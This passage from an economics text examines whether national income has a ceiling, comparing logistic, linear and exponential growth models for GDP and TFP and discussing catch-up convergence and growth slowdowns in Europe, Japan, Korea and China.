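American GDP was about $0.54 trillion in 1960 and the fitted rate r was 8% a year, so the curve's midpoint fell around 2010. The curve reaches about $23 trillion in 2025, but actual GDP that year was almost $31 trillion, above the curve's upper limit.

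German GDP exceeded its ceiling in 2023. Japan and Britain had exceeded theirs before Ray published them. Japan's GDP was above $6 trillion in 2012, and Britain's was above $3 trillion in 2007. A fitted curve runs through the middle of the data, so some years can lie above its top. These figures depend on exchange rates as well as inflation. The yen lost almost half its value against the dollar between 2012 and 2024, so Japan's GDP shrank by about a third in dollars while it grew in yen.

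Ray supports his method with the dates at which one economy overtakes another. His curves show Japan passing Britain in 1966, which is about right, but this is weak support because he used data from that period to fit the curves. They show Germany passing Britain in 2000, which is wrong, since Germany's GDP in dollars was already well above Britain's in 1970. They also show India passing Britain in 2022, which happened. That was a real forecast, but an easy one because the two economies were almost the same size in 2020. The forecast that India will pass Japan in 2047 is a harder test. By 2025, India's GDP was already within about 5% of Japan's.

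In *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth*, Ron Nielsen (2015) calculated a ceiling for world GDP of $216 trillion in 2005 dollars, almost four times its 2014 level. He corrected for inflation, which avoids the problem with nominal ceilings. But he did not consider this ceiling the likely outcome. In his main fit, which used data from 1960 to 2014, the growth rate settles at about 2.5% a year. World GDP reaches $546 trillion in 2100 and keeps rising, which he thought the planet could not sustain.

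The lasting ceiling of $216 trillion comes from a more hopeful alternative, in which Nielsen used only the years from 1980 and assumed that the growth rate falls in a straight line as GDP rises. He also tried assuming that the growth rate falls in a straight line over time, which makes world GDP peak at $380 trillion in 2158 and then decline. Both versions use the same data, so the difference between them comes entirely from the choice of formula.

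### Estimating a ceiling from early data

Nielsen's calculation shows why ceilings are so uncertain. The straight line behind his ceiling is:

growth rate = 3.54% − 0.0164% × GDP in trillions of dollars

Growth reaches zero when GDP is 3.54 / 0.0164, or about $216 trillion, but the data stop at $58 trillion, so most of the line is extrapolation. If the growth rate at the 2000 level of $41 trillion is right but the slope is off by up to 20%, the ceiling could be anywhere between about $187 trillion and $259 trillion. An error of this size is easy to make because yearly growth rates fluctuate so much.

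At an earlier stage there may be no visible slope at all. Modis calculated how far a logistic curve falls behind the exponential curve that it resembles at the start:

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential is above the logistic |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| about 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 33% |
| about 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |

He considered a gap of 25% unmistakable, so a process has to reach about a fifth of its ceiling before it is clearly not exponential. China and India had not yet visibly departed from exponential growth, so he put their ceilings at at least five times their income at the time. He based the upper limit on an analogy with seedlings, which are most vulnerable before they reach 5 to 10% of their final height. He assumed that the two economies were past this stage and concluded that they could grow at most about tenfold. This limit comes from the analogy, because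 the income data contain no sign of a ceiling.

Even the 25% rule is optimistic, because a researcher does not know the original exponential, and a slightly slower one will fit the data much better. For example, a logistic curve with an initial growth rate of 3% takes 52 years to rise from 5% to 20% of its ceiling. An exponential that grows by 2.7% a year and passes through the same two endpoints stays within 3% of the logistic curve throughout that period.

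Once growth has clearly slowed, an exponential curve no longer fits, but other curves still do. Suppose that income is now 100 and grows by 2% a year, and that the growth rate is currently falling by 1% of its value each year, so that it will be about 1.98% next year. At least three curves match these figures: a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve, and the damped growth that Groth and colleagues described, with a damping coefficient of 0.5.

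| Curve | Income after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 154 | 207 | 273 | 300 |
| Gompertz | 156 | 220 | 354 | 739 |
| Damped growth | 156 | 225 | 400 | none |

After 25 years the three paths are still within about 1.5% of each other, even though one is more than halfway to its ceiling and another has no ceiling. Someone who fits only the logistic curve will get a good fit and a definite ceiling, but that ceiling depends on the choice of curve.

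A ceiling becomes easier to estimate after the midpoint, when each period's increase starts to shrink. But the midpoint is also hard to find, and Modis's 90% range for the midpoint of American real income runs from 1991 to 2020. Income in 2005 dollars was about $32,000 in 1991 and $48,000 in 2020. Since a logistic curve is at about half its ceiling at the midpoint, the ceiling could be anywhere from roughly $60,000 to $100,000. This range applies only if the true curve is logistic, so it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

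### A good fit is not a mechanism

S-curves have a firm basis in the spread of innovations. Adoption is slow at first because few people can pass on their experience of a new machine or product. It speeds up as more people adopt it and tell others, then slows when few are left to persuade. The share of adopters cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must have a ceiling. Edwin Mansfield, an American economist, used logistic curves to describe how new techniques spread among firms. Metcalfe stresses in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that the logistic curve is only one result of a more general process in which rival innovations compete. The curve can take other forms if the conditions of competition change.

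National income has no such natural maximum, because it is not a share of anything and the goods it includes keep changing. Modis argues that competition and limited resources produce logistic growth in an economy as they do in nature, but he does not identify the resource that is running out or measure how much is left. His "ultimate argument" is how well the curve fits. Ray suggests dwindling natural resources, natural disasters, pandemics, outdated technology and wars as causes of stagnation, but does not test any of them.

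A close fit to past data is weak evidence for an S-curve, because such a curve can fit almost any series that rises and then slows. The American curve for nominal data fitted eighty years that included the Depression and a world war, but it diverged from the actual figures within five years.

Modis also allows for exceptions that make his theory hard to refute. Germany's real income follows one logistic curve before the Second World War and a different one after it. He explains the break as a "mutation", like one species turning into another, and says conquest or a complete restructuring of the economy could have the same effect elsewhere. If any sufficiently large change can start a new curve, a ceiling holds only until the next such change, whose timing the theory does not predict.

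A physical limit might still exist, but researchers would have to look for it in measurements of energy, materials and the environment. Nielsen warns against calling his own figure of $216 trillion the planet's carrying capacity, because ecological conditions determine how much output the planet can support, and a curve fitted to GDP contains no information about them.

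## Is growth linear rather than exponential?

Past growth is weak evidence about whether income has a ceiling, but stronger evidence about whether its yearly increases keep getting larger, as in exponential growth, or stay the same size, as in linear growth. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have compared the two curves, first for GDP per capita and later for total factor productivity (TFP).

### Have the yearly increases stayed constant?

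Wibe and Carlén (2006), in *Is Post-War Economic Growth Exponential?*, examined GDP per capita in 25 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They used the Box-Cox transformation, which covers both curves with one formula:

(y^λ − 1) / λ = a + b × t

With λ = 1, income y rises along a straight line. As λ approaches zero, the left side of the equation becomes the logarithm of y, and growth becomes exponential. Values in between produce damped growth, with λ equal to the damping coefficient β. Researchers can estimate λ by finding the value that makes the observed data most probable. Wibe and Carlén concluded that growth was "more or less" linear and definitely not exponential.

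Kitov and Kitov (2021), in *Real GDP per capita*, looked at the yearly increases themselves in 17 rich countries. Their income figures give these averages:

| Average yearly increase in GDP per capita, 2011 dollars | 1960–2000 | 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 696 | 525 |
| Germany | 527 | 712 |
| United Kingdom | 454 | 340 |
| France | 540 | 284 |
| Italy | 582 | 92 |
| Japan | 671 | 304 |

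These figures are far below what exponential growth would have produced. If American income had kept growing at its 1960–2000 rate of about 2.4% a year, the average annual increase after 2000 would have been about $1,300 instead of $525.

The data do not fit a constant increase very well either. The increases fell by almost half in France and by about 85% in Italy, but rose by a third in Germany. Kitov and Kitov expect such departures to fade with time, but Japan's has lasted since the early 1990s. They also set aside as outliers nine economies that grew much faster than the rest, including Norway, Ireland and South Korea.

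Even for the United States, the data cannot show exactly how constant the increases are. Their standard deviation is about $650, as large as the average increase. The best-fitting trend has them growing by $1 a year, with a margin of error of very roughly $10 in either direction. Under exponential growth, they would grow by about $12 a year, which is just outside that range. A rise of $4 or $5 a year would be too small to detect.

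The choice of database also affects the result. American increases after 2000 were 75% of the earlier average in the Maddison Project data behind the table, but 99% in the Conference Board's data.

More recent figures still look linear. Between 2007 and 2025, American GDP per capita rose by an average of about $600 a year in 2005 dollars, roughly the same as between 1960 and 2000.

### A test that allows for lasting shocks

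Fitting a curve directly to income can be misleading, because income does not always return to its old path after a shock. If a recession permanently lowers GDP per capita by 5%, every later year lies below the old line. Those years look like many separate pieces of evidence about the curve, although they all reflect one event. Lange and colleagues studied 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013 and could rule out this kind of persistence only for Switzerland. (They left out Germany because of reunification.)

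They therefore modelled the yearly increases instead of the level:

increase in year t = b × (1 + r)^(t−1) + error

Here r is the growth rate of the increases. If r is zero, income grows linearly. If income grows exponentially at 2% a year, r is also 2%. The errors follow an autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model, in which this year's deviation can depend on the previous three years.

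For each country, Lange and colleagues tried 50 values of r between 0 and 6%. They kept the value with the best score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They then repeated the exercise without the years after 2007 and without the 1960s:

| Number of countries | r = 0 (linear) | r between 0 and 1% | r above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–2013 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
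| 1960–2007 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 1970–2013 | 13 | 1 | 4 |

When all years are included, growth was linear in 11 countries, among them the United States, France and Canada. The highest estimate of r, 6% for Italy, is not credible, since a slightly different criterion gives zero. The 2018 journal version of the study also finds linear growth in 11 countries, and exponential growth above the usual 2–3% in only two.

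Most of the linear results disappear without the crisis years. Britain's r rises from 0.25% to 3.2%, and the American r from zero to 0.7%. This is partly because the method squares each deviation, so a collapse like that of 2009 counts heavily.

Whether to include those years depends on what caused the slump. If the crisis was a one-off shock, six bad years at the end of the sample make exponential growth look linear. If the trend had already slowed, as the early start of the American slowdown suggests, leaving those years out discards evidence. Lange and colleagues conclude only that their results cast doubt on exponential growth.

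Dropping the 1960s matters much less. This check is useful because Europe was still catching up with the United States in that decade, and the end of that process could have changed the shape of the growth curve.

Straight lines also fit output per hour better than exponential curves in 28 of the 36 advanced economies that the consultancy SQW studied between 1950 and 2014. The exponential fitted better in the United States, but American output per hour could curve upwards even if TFP grew linearly.

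### Linear growth in TFP

Philippon tested for linear growth in TFP rather than income. His main series includes the gains from better schooling. With the 1947 level set at 1, American TFP rises by about 0.0245 a year, which is 2.45% growth in the first year. By the late 1980s TFP has doubled, so the same increase amounts to 1.2% growth. If the trend continues, growth would be about 0.7% in 2047.

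To test this, Philippon imagined two forecasters in 1983 who know American TFP since 1947. One fits a straight line and the other an exponential curve, and both fit the past equally well. TFP had risen from 1 to almost 1.9 in those 36 years. By 2019, the straight line rises to about 2.8 and the exponential curve to about 3.5. Actual TFP that year was close to the straight line.

A single dividing year could be a lucky choice, so he also used each model to make a new forecast every year from 1900 on. Each forecast used a weighted average of past increments or growth rates, with more weight on recent years. The exponential model's growth rate could therefore fall as TFP slowed. Its errors were still about 25% larger than the linear model's at a ten-year horizon and more than 40% larger at twenty years. In each of 23 countries, the linear model's ten-year errors were smaller.

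The exponential model tends to forecast too high after a decade of strong growth. It extrapolates the higher growth rate from a higher level, whereas the linear model adds only further increases of the same size.

On this view there was no slowdown in American TFP after the war, because nobody should have expected a constant growth rate in the first place. But the linear model does not explain away the slowdown elsewhere. Measured in units of the American TFP level of 1947, yearly increments changed as follows:

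| Average yearly increment in TFP | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |

In the euro area and Japan, the increments themselves fell by more than half, to well below the American level. Philippon therefore thinks the end of catch-up cannot fully explain the decline there.

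### Why income can still curve upwards

Firms add capital as TFP rises, so output per hour should curve upwards even if TFP grows in a straight line. Philippon tested the capital part of this argument separately. His model implies that capital per hour, raised to the power 0.7 (one minus capital's share of income), should grow in a straight line. A line fitted to data from 1947–1983 gave a useful forecast of this measure up to 2019. Combined with the TFP forecast, it also predicted the gentle upward curve of output per hour. An exponential curve fitted directly to output per hour gave forecasts that were too high.

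How long income will keep rising by ever larger amounts is less certain, because American TFP grew linearly only if the gains from education are counted. Without them, the increases in TFP shrink somewhat over time, although the decline is not statistically significant.

Another version of the model fits about as well. In it, technology makes an hour of work of a given quality more effective by a constant amount each year, while better education raises the quality of the hours. If education stopped improving, output per hour would eventually rise by constant rather than growing amounts. Philippon sees no clear statistical reason to choose between the two versions, and he prefers his main one partly because it is simpler to use.

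### Breaks in 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line cannot describe several centuries. If American TFP had always risen by its postwar increment, it would have been zero around 1906. Philippon therefore divides history into periods of linear growth, with a sudden change in the increment between them. He uses Britain for the years before 1914 and the United States for the later ones, since each was then close to the technological frontier:

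| Period | Yearly increment (TFP in 1890 = 1) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.0014 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| Britain, 1830–1914 | 0.0058 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| United States, 1890–1933 | 0.017 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| United States, 1933–2019 | 0.057 | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Growth slows within each period and jumps at the start of the next. A statistical test finds only one break in 130 years of American data, most likely in 1933, though any date from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War is plausible. Philippon attributes the break to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, decades after their invention. The British break around 1830 corresponds to the Industrial Revolution.

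The first break is harder to explain because it falls somewhere between 1650 and 1700, before the usual date for the Industrial Revolution. The British series also only approximates TFP. No reliable record of hours worked exists for the period, so Philippon estimated TFP from GDP per capita, assuming that hours per person stayed constant. People probably worked more as cottage industry spread, so some of the apparent TFP growth may have come from longer hours.

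A linear model with enough breaks can approximate any curve, including an exponential one. A good fit over several centuries is therefore weaker evidence for linear growth than a good forecast would be.

### How strong is the evidence?

Smaller forecast errors show which model did better, but not how strongly the data favour it. A likelihood ratio measures this more directly by dividing the probability of the observed data under one model by their probability under the other. Someone who starts with even odds and finds a ratio of 50 should be 98% confident in the favoured model.

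For American TFP since 1954, the simplest versions of the two models give a ratio of about 50 in favour of linear growth. Most of that advantage comes from the size of the random shocks rather than the shape of the trend. In the simple linear model, shocks have a constant absolute size, so they shrink as a percentage of TFP as TFP rises, whereas in the exponential model the percentage stays the same. American growth became steadier after the 1950s, which favours the linear model whatever the cause.

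If both models allow volatility to change over time, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely would then give the linear model a 61% chance, and someone who initially gave it a 10% chance would give it 15%.

Philippon treats the greater stability of growth rates as evidence for his model. Their standard deviation fell from 4.9% before the war to 1.5% after it, while that of the absolute changes stayed about the same. This evidence is less persuasive because economists have other explanations for the greater stability, such as better monetary policy and better control of inventories.

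If both models have breaks at Philippon's dates, the long British series is thousands of times more probable under the exponential model than under the linear one. The exact figure is unreliable, because each model then has eleven parameters, which are difficult to estimate together, and the series only approximates TFP. Still, the result suggests that much of the linear model's success over the very long run comes from the breaks rather than the straight lines between them.

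### A Bayesian comparison

Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, compared the models again in February 2026, this time using explicit probabilities. They started by giving the exponential model a 90% chance of being the better one and the linear model a 10% chance.

The increment in one model and the growth rate in the other could drift over time, and the researchers re-estimated both every year from the data available up to then. Each model then produced a probability distribution for American TFP ten years ahead. A model scored well if it had given a high probability to the value that occurred. The researchers added up the logarithms of these scores from 1900 to 2022 and used the difference between the two totals to update the odds between the models.

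A lead of 3 on this logarithmic scale would normally multiply the odds by 20. Jones and colleagues considered this too sensitive to a few unusual years, so they divided every lead by four, which means a lead of 3 only about doubles the odds.

The probability of the linear model stayed near 10% until about the 1970s. It then rose to almost 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s after the productivity revival. The earlier data were inconclusive because growth was slow before the First World War and then accelerated in the 1930s. In 1957 Robert Solow described technical progress as roughly exponential, using data for 1909–1949 that could not have shown it to be linear.

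The final figure probably overstates the certainty. The ten-year forecasts made in 1990 and 1991 share nine years, so the same boom or slump affects the score many times. Dividing each lead by four only partly corrects for this.

However, the result does not depend on how the models treat volatility. Jones and colleagues let the size of the shocks change three times in each model, and the linear model still ended up close to 100%. It also did better when they ignored probabilities and compared only the central forecasts. Its average squared error ten years ahead was less than half that of the exponential model.

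They also replaced the drifting trends with trends that stay constant between sudden breaks. The linear model performed better even when they allowed it one break and the exponential model two. But their American data begin in 1890, so this result does not resolve the objection based on the long British series.

### Other countries and professional forecasters

Jones and colleagues repeated the test for 23 countries, with data from 1950 to 2022. The linear model made smaller ten-year errors for every country except Ireland. Irish GDP is a poor measure of the country's own output, because foreign multinationals record large profits there.

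South Korea and Taiwan also grew roughly linearly, despite decades of very fast growth. The evidence for China was ambiguous. Its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then began to rise quickly, much as American TFP did in the 1930s, and growth accelerated again between 2000 and 2010.

These countries are not 23 independent tests, because most of them grew fast after the war while they caught up with the United States and then slowed down. An exponential model will overshoot in such cases even if growth later settles at a steady rate. The more careful July 2026 version of the paper claims strong evidence for linear growth only in the United States and describes the international data as consistent with it.

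The linear model also matched professional forecasts much better than the exponential model did. Jones and colleagues compared the models with TFP forecasts they derived from two sources: ten-year forecasts of labour productivity from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which go back to 1992, and official projections from the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The exception was the Council's optimistic projections of 2017–2021. Where the linear model and the survey disagreed, the linear model was usually closer to what happened, especially between 2010 and 2020.

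This does not mean that the forecasters believe in linear growth. They publish a single average growth rate for the whole decade, which doesn't show whether they expect growth within it to be linear or exponential. At TFP growth of 1% a year, the two paths are only about 0.5% apart after ten years. A forecaster who believes in exponential growth but regularly lowers the expected rate would produce much the same numbers.

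### What linear growth would mean for the future

Jones and colleagues say they can reject the strong upward curve of exponential growth, but not a weaker one. Whether growth is linear or curves weakly upward makes little difference over the next few years, but a considerable one by the end of the century. The table compares three curves that all pass through the levels Philippon's straight line gives for American TFP in 1947 and 2019. The middle curve has a damping coefficient of 0.5, halfway between exponential and linear growth.

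| Curve | TFP growth in 2019 | TFP growth in 2100 | TFP level in 2100 (2019 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| Halfway | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| Exponential | 1.4% | 1.4% | 3.1 |

The growth rate falls towards zero on the first two curves, but neither has a ceiling. The tests do not rule out a ceiling, because none of them included an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off but is almost straight around its midpoint. They do show that the slowdown in American TFP is not evidence of a ceiling, because increments of constant size are enough to produce that slowdown.

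All three paths also assume that no further break occurs. Philippon suggests a model in which the increment normally stays constant, but each year there is a 0.5 to 1% chance that a new technological era begins and the increment is reset to a percentage of the TFP level already reached. If such breaks continued to occur, the growth rate would not fall to zero, and growth would look roughly exponential over the very long run.

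On these odds, the chance of at least one break in the next fifty years is between about 20% and 40%. This is little more than a guess, because it is based on three past breaks. Those breaks also varied widely in size. The one around 1830 set the yearly increment at about 0.8% of the existing level, roughly the current growth rate of American TFP on the straight line. A break of that size today would hardly be noticeable, while one like that of the 1930s would raise TFP growth to more than 3% a year.

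Recent American growth has been faster than the linear model implies. For private business, the model implies that output per hour grew by about 1.4% a year between 2007 and 2019, close to the actual 1.5%. For 2019–2025 it implies about 1.3%, but the actual rate was 2.2%. Growth was also well above the implied rate between 1995 and 2004, and then fell back. It could take a long time to tell whether the current episode is different. Philippon estimates that a forecaster using his method would not have recognised the British break of 1830 until about 1850.

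## How much of the decline is the end of catching up?

In the euro area and Japan, yearly productivity gains have shrunk in absolute terms as well as in percentages, so linear growth alone cannot explain the slowdown there. The end of catching up may also have contributed. In 1950 these countries were much poorer than the United States, and they could grow quickly by building up capital and adopting existing technology. This became harder as the gap narrowed.

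### Why growth slows as capital builds up

The standard account of this process is the growth model in Solow (1956), *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, which assumes that people save and invest a constant fraction of output. Suppose they save 20%, that 5% of the capital stock wears out each year, and that population and technology stay the same. Suppose also that 1% more capital per worker raises output by a third of 1%, so doubling a worker's equipment raises output by only 26%.

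| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Investment | Wear and tear | Output growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 63 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 79 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 1.0% |
| 400 | 100 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0% |

In the first row, investment is four times as large as wear and tear, so capital grows by 15% a year and output by almost 5%. As capital grows, wear and tear rises in proportion, while output and saving rise more slowly. Once capital reaches 400, all investment goes into replacing what wears out and growth stops, a condition economists call the steady state.

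Higher saving raises the steady state but does not keep growth going. If people saved 30% of output instead of 20%, output would climb to about 122 and level off again.

Output has a ceiling in this example only because technology never improves. If technology makes every hour of work 2% more effective each year, the same capital yields more output, people save more, and investment again exceeds wear and tear. In the long run, output per worker then grows by 2% a year. The saving rate affects the level of output per worker but not its long-run growth rate, as Solow explained in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987).

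In this model, growth slows after a rapid period because the country is approaching a path that may itself be rising, so the slowdown is not a sign of a ceiling.

### How fast the gap closes

For a country not too far below its steady path, a simple formula gives the approximate growth rate:

growth of income = growth of the steady path + λ × ln(y\* / y)

Here y is the country's income, y\* is its income on the steady path, and λ is the speed of convergence. If λ is 2% a year and income is half of y\*, the extra growth is 0.02 × ln 2, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the path rises by 2% a year, the country's income grows by 3.4%. After 35 years its income has reached 71% of the path and the extra growth has halved to 0.7 points. After 70 years the figures are 84% and 0.35 points.

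The speed depends on how quickly the returns to capital diminish:

λ = (n + g + δ) × (1 − α − β)

The first bracket is the sum of population growth, technological progress and the rate at which capital wears out. In the second, α is the share of income that goes to physical capital and β is the share that goes to human capital, meaning skills and education. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, put the first bracket at 6% and both shares at one third, which gives a speed of 2%. Solow's original model has no human capital, so β is zero, the speed is 4% and the extra growth halves in about 17 years.

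They then looked at growth between 1960 and 1985 in 98 countries and found that the poor ones did not grow faster on average than the rich ones. Among 22 OECD members, the poorer countries did grow faster, and income in 1960 alone accounted for almost half of the differences in growth. After allowing for differences in investment, population growth and schooling, they found convergence in both groups, at 1.4% a year in the large group and 2.0% in the OECD. Each country seems to approach its own steady path, which may lie well below the American one. Economists call this conditional convergence.

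The OECD result partly reflects which countries are members. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, point out that Argentina was about as rich as Germany or France in 1890. It later fell behind, so it is missing from most lists of rich countries that converged.

### Western Europe and Japan after the war

Maddison's estimates allow a rough check of the formula. The predictions below assume that each country was heading for the American level of income.

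| GDP per capita, % of US level | 1950 | 1973, predicted at λ = 2% | 1973, predicted at λ = 4% | 1973, actual | 1998, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 | 36 | 53 | 69 | 75 |
| Germany | 41 | 57 | 70 | 72 | 65 |
| France | 55 | 69 | 79 | 79 | 72 |
| United Kingdom | 72 | 81 | 88 | 72 | 68 |

Countries that were poorer in 1950 gained on the United States faster, as the model implies. The faster of the two catch-up speeds fits Germany and France very well. But Japan caught up more quickly than either speed predicts, and Britain did not catch up at all.

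One reason for the mismatch is that catching up involves more than capital. A poor country can import technology, and it can move underemployed farm workers into factories where they produce more. Both raise total factor productivity (TFP), but these gains end as the country runs out of spare farm workers and has less left to copy. Britain had few farm workers to move even in 1950.

After 1973 the three European countries fell back relative to the United States, although the formula predicts further gains. Shorter working hours explain part of this, since the table shows income per person, not output per hour. In the model, Europe's steady path must have been lower than America's. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a lower steady path can explain almost any failure to catch up.

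### Korea, Taiwan and China

South Korea and Taiwan began their catch-up later and kept it going for longer. Pritchett and Summers list growth in GDP per capita during and after the fast periods:

| | Fast period | Growth a year | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
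| China | 1977–1991 | 7.6% | 8.6% |

China's second fast period was still under way when these data ended in 2010, but growth has since slowed a great deal. Clark and Higgins (2023), in *Can China Catch Up with Greece?*, divide the growth of total GDP into its sources:

| China, percentage points a year | 2001–2008 | 2008–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Quantity and quality of labour | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
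| TFP | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| GDP growth | 10.5 | 8.2 | 5.6 |

In China, total factor productivity (TFP) growth slowed first, and capital's contribution to growth fell after 2015. China still invests about 40% of its GDP, but each further addition to its large capital stock raises output by less, as in the Solow model. These figures are official. In an alternative series, the economy grew only 3.4% a year in 2015–2022, and TFP growth was slightly below zero.

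In Clark and Higgins's central projection, China's investment falls to a quarter of GDP by 2035 and its growth drops to 1.9%. Income per person would then still be about 15% below Greece's 2022 level. If that is right, China's growth will slow to the rate typical of rich countries long before its income catches up with theirs.

### Is there an income level at which growth slows?

Several studies have looked for a typical income at which fast growth ends. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2011), in *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down*, counted a slowdown when three conditions held:

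- Income per person had grown by at least 3.5% a year over the previous seven years.
- Growth over the next seven years was at least two percentage points lower.
- Income per person was above $10,000, in 2005 dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries.

Among countries other than oil exporters, slowdowns between 1957 and 2007 came at an average income of $16,740 and cut average growth from 5.6% to 2.1% a year. A slowdown was most likely when a country's income was about 58% of the leading country's. Most of the lost growth was in total factor productivity (TFP), whose contribution fell from 3.0 points to 0.1, while capital's contribution fell only from 2.4 to 1.8. The end of catching up therefore seems to have much more to do with technology and the movement of workers than with diminishing returns to capital.

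The threshold is less secure. *Growth Slowdowns Redux* (Eichengreen, Park and Shin, 2013) used newer data and found two clusters of slowdowns, at incomes of $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000. The lower cluster arose partly because the date of South Korea's slowdown moved from 1997, when income was $17,843, to 1989, when it was $10,570. Austria in 1960 and Mexico in 1980 joined it because revised figures lifted their incomes just above the $10,000 cut-off. The researchers did not look for slowdowns below that cut-off, so the lower cluster may only reflect where they set it.

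China illustrates the problem. The first study projected that China's income per person would reach $16,740 between 2015 and 2017. In the revised data, that income was $7,129 in 2010, lower than the earlier data showed for 2007, so under the same growth assumptions it would reach $16,740 between about 2020 and 2023. But China's growth had begun to slow by 2012, when its income per person in the revised data was still below $10,000.

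### Regression to the mean

Pritchett and Summers argue that fast growth usually ends, whatever a country's income, because unusually high growth rates tend to fall back towards the average (regression to the mean). A country's growth in a given decade depends partly on lasting strengths and partly on luck and passing circumstances. The fastest growers have usually had luck as well as strengths, and their growth tends to slow because the luck doesn't usually last.

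They found that growth in one decade was only weakly related to growth in the next, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.36. A country that grew five percentage points faster than average in one decade would be expected to grow only one or two points faster than average in the next. Of 28 periods in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year, 21 had ended, 19 of them in a slowdown. The median period lasted nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1% a year, close to the world average.

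These figures make fast growth look somewhat more fragile than it is. The method selects periods because they were exceptionally fast, so most of them were almost certain to end in a slowdown. The weak correlation between decades does not have this problem, because it covers all countries with enough data.

Pritchett and Summers also compared the two explanations. For a country with China's 2011 income and average growth, they put the risk of a sharp slowdown at 4.5%. The risk rose to 5.7% when they raised the country's income to $20,000, but to 14.4% when they gave it China's growth rate. Eichengreen and colleagues likewise found that faster growth makes a later slowdown more likely, which they see as a possible sign of regression to the mean.

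In 2013 the two explanations had different implications for India, which was growing by about 6% a year but was still far too poor to be near any threshold. Regression to the mean implied that India would slow down anyway. It also implied that China's income per person would grow by 5.0% a year over the next decade, compared with 9.7% in 2000–2010. Growth calculated from the official figures was about 5.6% a year.

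Regression to the mean describes a pattern without giving a cause, and leaves some of the most important cases unexplained. Taiwan grew by almost 7% a year for 32 years, and after Taiwan and South Korea slowed, both still grew at rates well above the world average. Gradual catch-up towards the frontier fits their record better than a run of luck.

The Solow model, however, cannot easily explain abrupt slowdowns. At a convergence speed of 2%, the extra growth from catching up shrinks by only about 13% in seven years. For growth to fall by two percentage points from one seven-year period to the next, a country would need to start with about 15 points of extra growth. Even at a convergence speed of 4%, it would need about eight. The end of catching up can therefore explain why European growth had to fall eventually, but not why it fell so sharply in the 1970s.

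In *Growth Slowdowns and the Middle-Income Trap*, Aiyar, Duval and colleagues (2013) separate slowdowns from the decline in growth expected as countries catch up. They count a slowdown only when growth drops suddenly, and for a sustained period, below the path that conditional convergence predicts.

Both explanations are about countries returning from exceptional growth to a more ordinary rate. Neither determines what that rate will be in future, and none of this evidence points to a ceiling on income.

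### How much of the slowdown does this explain?

The United States had no richer large economy to catch up with, so its slowdown roughly measures the slowdown at the technological frontier. Any decline elsewhere beyond the American one may reflect the end of catching up. The table makes this comparison using growth rates of GDP per capita from Maddison and the national accounts. A negative number means growth improved relative to the United States.

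| Fall in growth, percentage points | 1950–73 to 1973–98 | Part not shared with the US | 1973–98 to 2007–19 | Part not shared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5.8 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Germany | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| France | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| United Kingdom | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| United States | 0.5 | – | 1.0 | – |

On this measure, the end of catching up accounts for up to 80 or 90% of the first slowdown in Japan, Germany and France. The true share is probably lower, because the calculation also includes everything else specific to those countries, such as shorter working hours. The share is close to zero in Britain, which had not been catching up.

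In the second slowdown, by contrast, most or all of the decline in Germany, France and Britain matches the decline in the United States. Japan's growth rate fell by a further 0.8 points, but its income was still well below the American level.

Europe stopped catching up with American productivity in the mid-1990s, but whether it had fully caught up depends on the data. Fernald and Inklaar cite one dataset in which TFP in the major European countries had roughly reached the American level by then, and another in which none of them ever reached it. In both, Europe later lost ground. European countries also stopped converging on each other. The standard deviation of their TFP levels fell from about 17% in 1985 to 9% in 2001, then rose to 13% by 2015.

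The end of catching up cannot explain the part of the slowdown that Europe shared with the United States. The Solow model takes the rate of technological progress as given, so it cannot explain that part either.

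## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

To explain why growth slowed at the technological frontier, economists need a theory of where technology comes from. Most start with research. People look for ideas, such as a better seed or a new way to run a factory, and the ideas they find make other people more productive. If ideas are getting harder to find, growth can slow even as the number of researchers rises.

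### How research can produce steady growth

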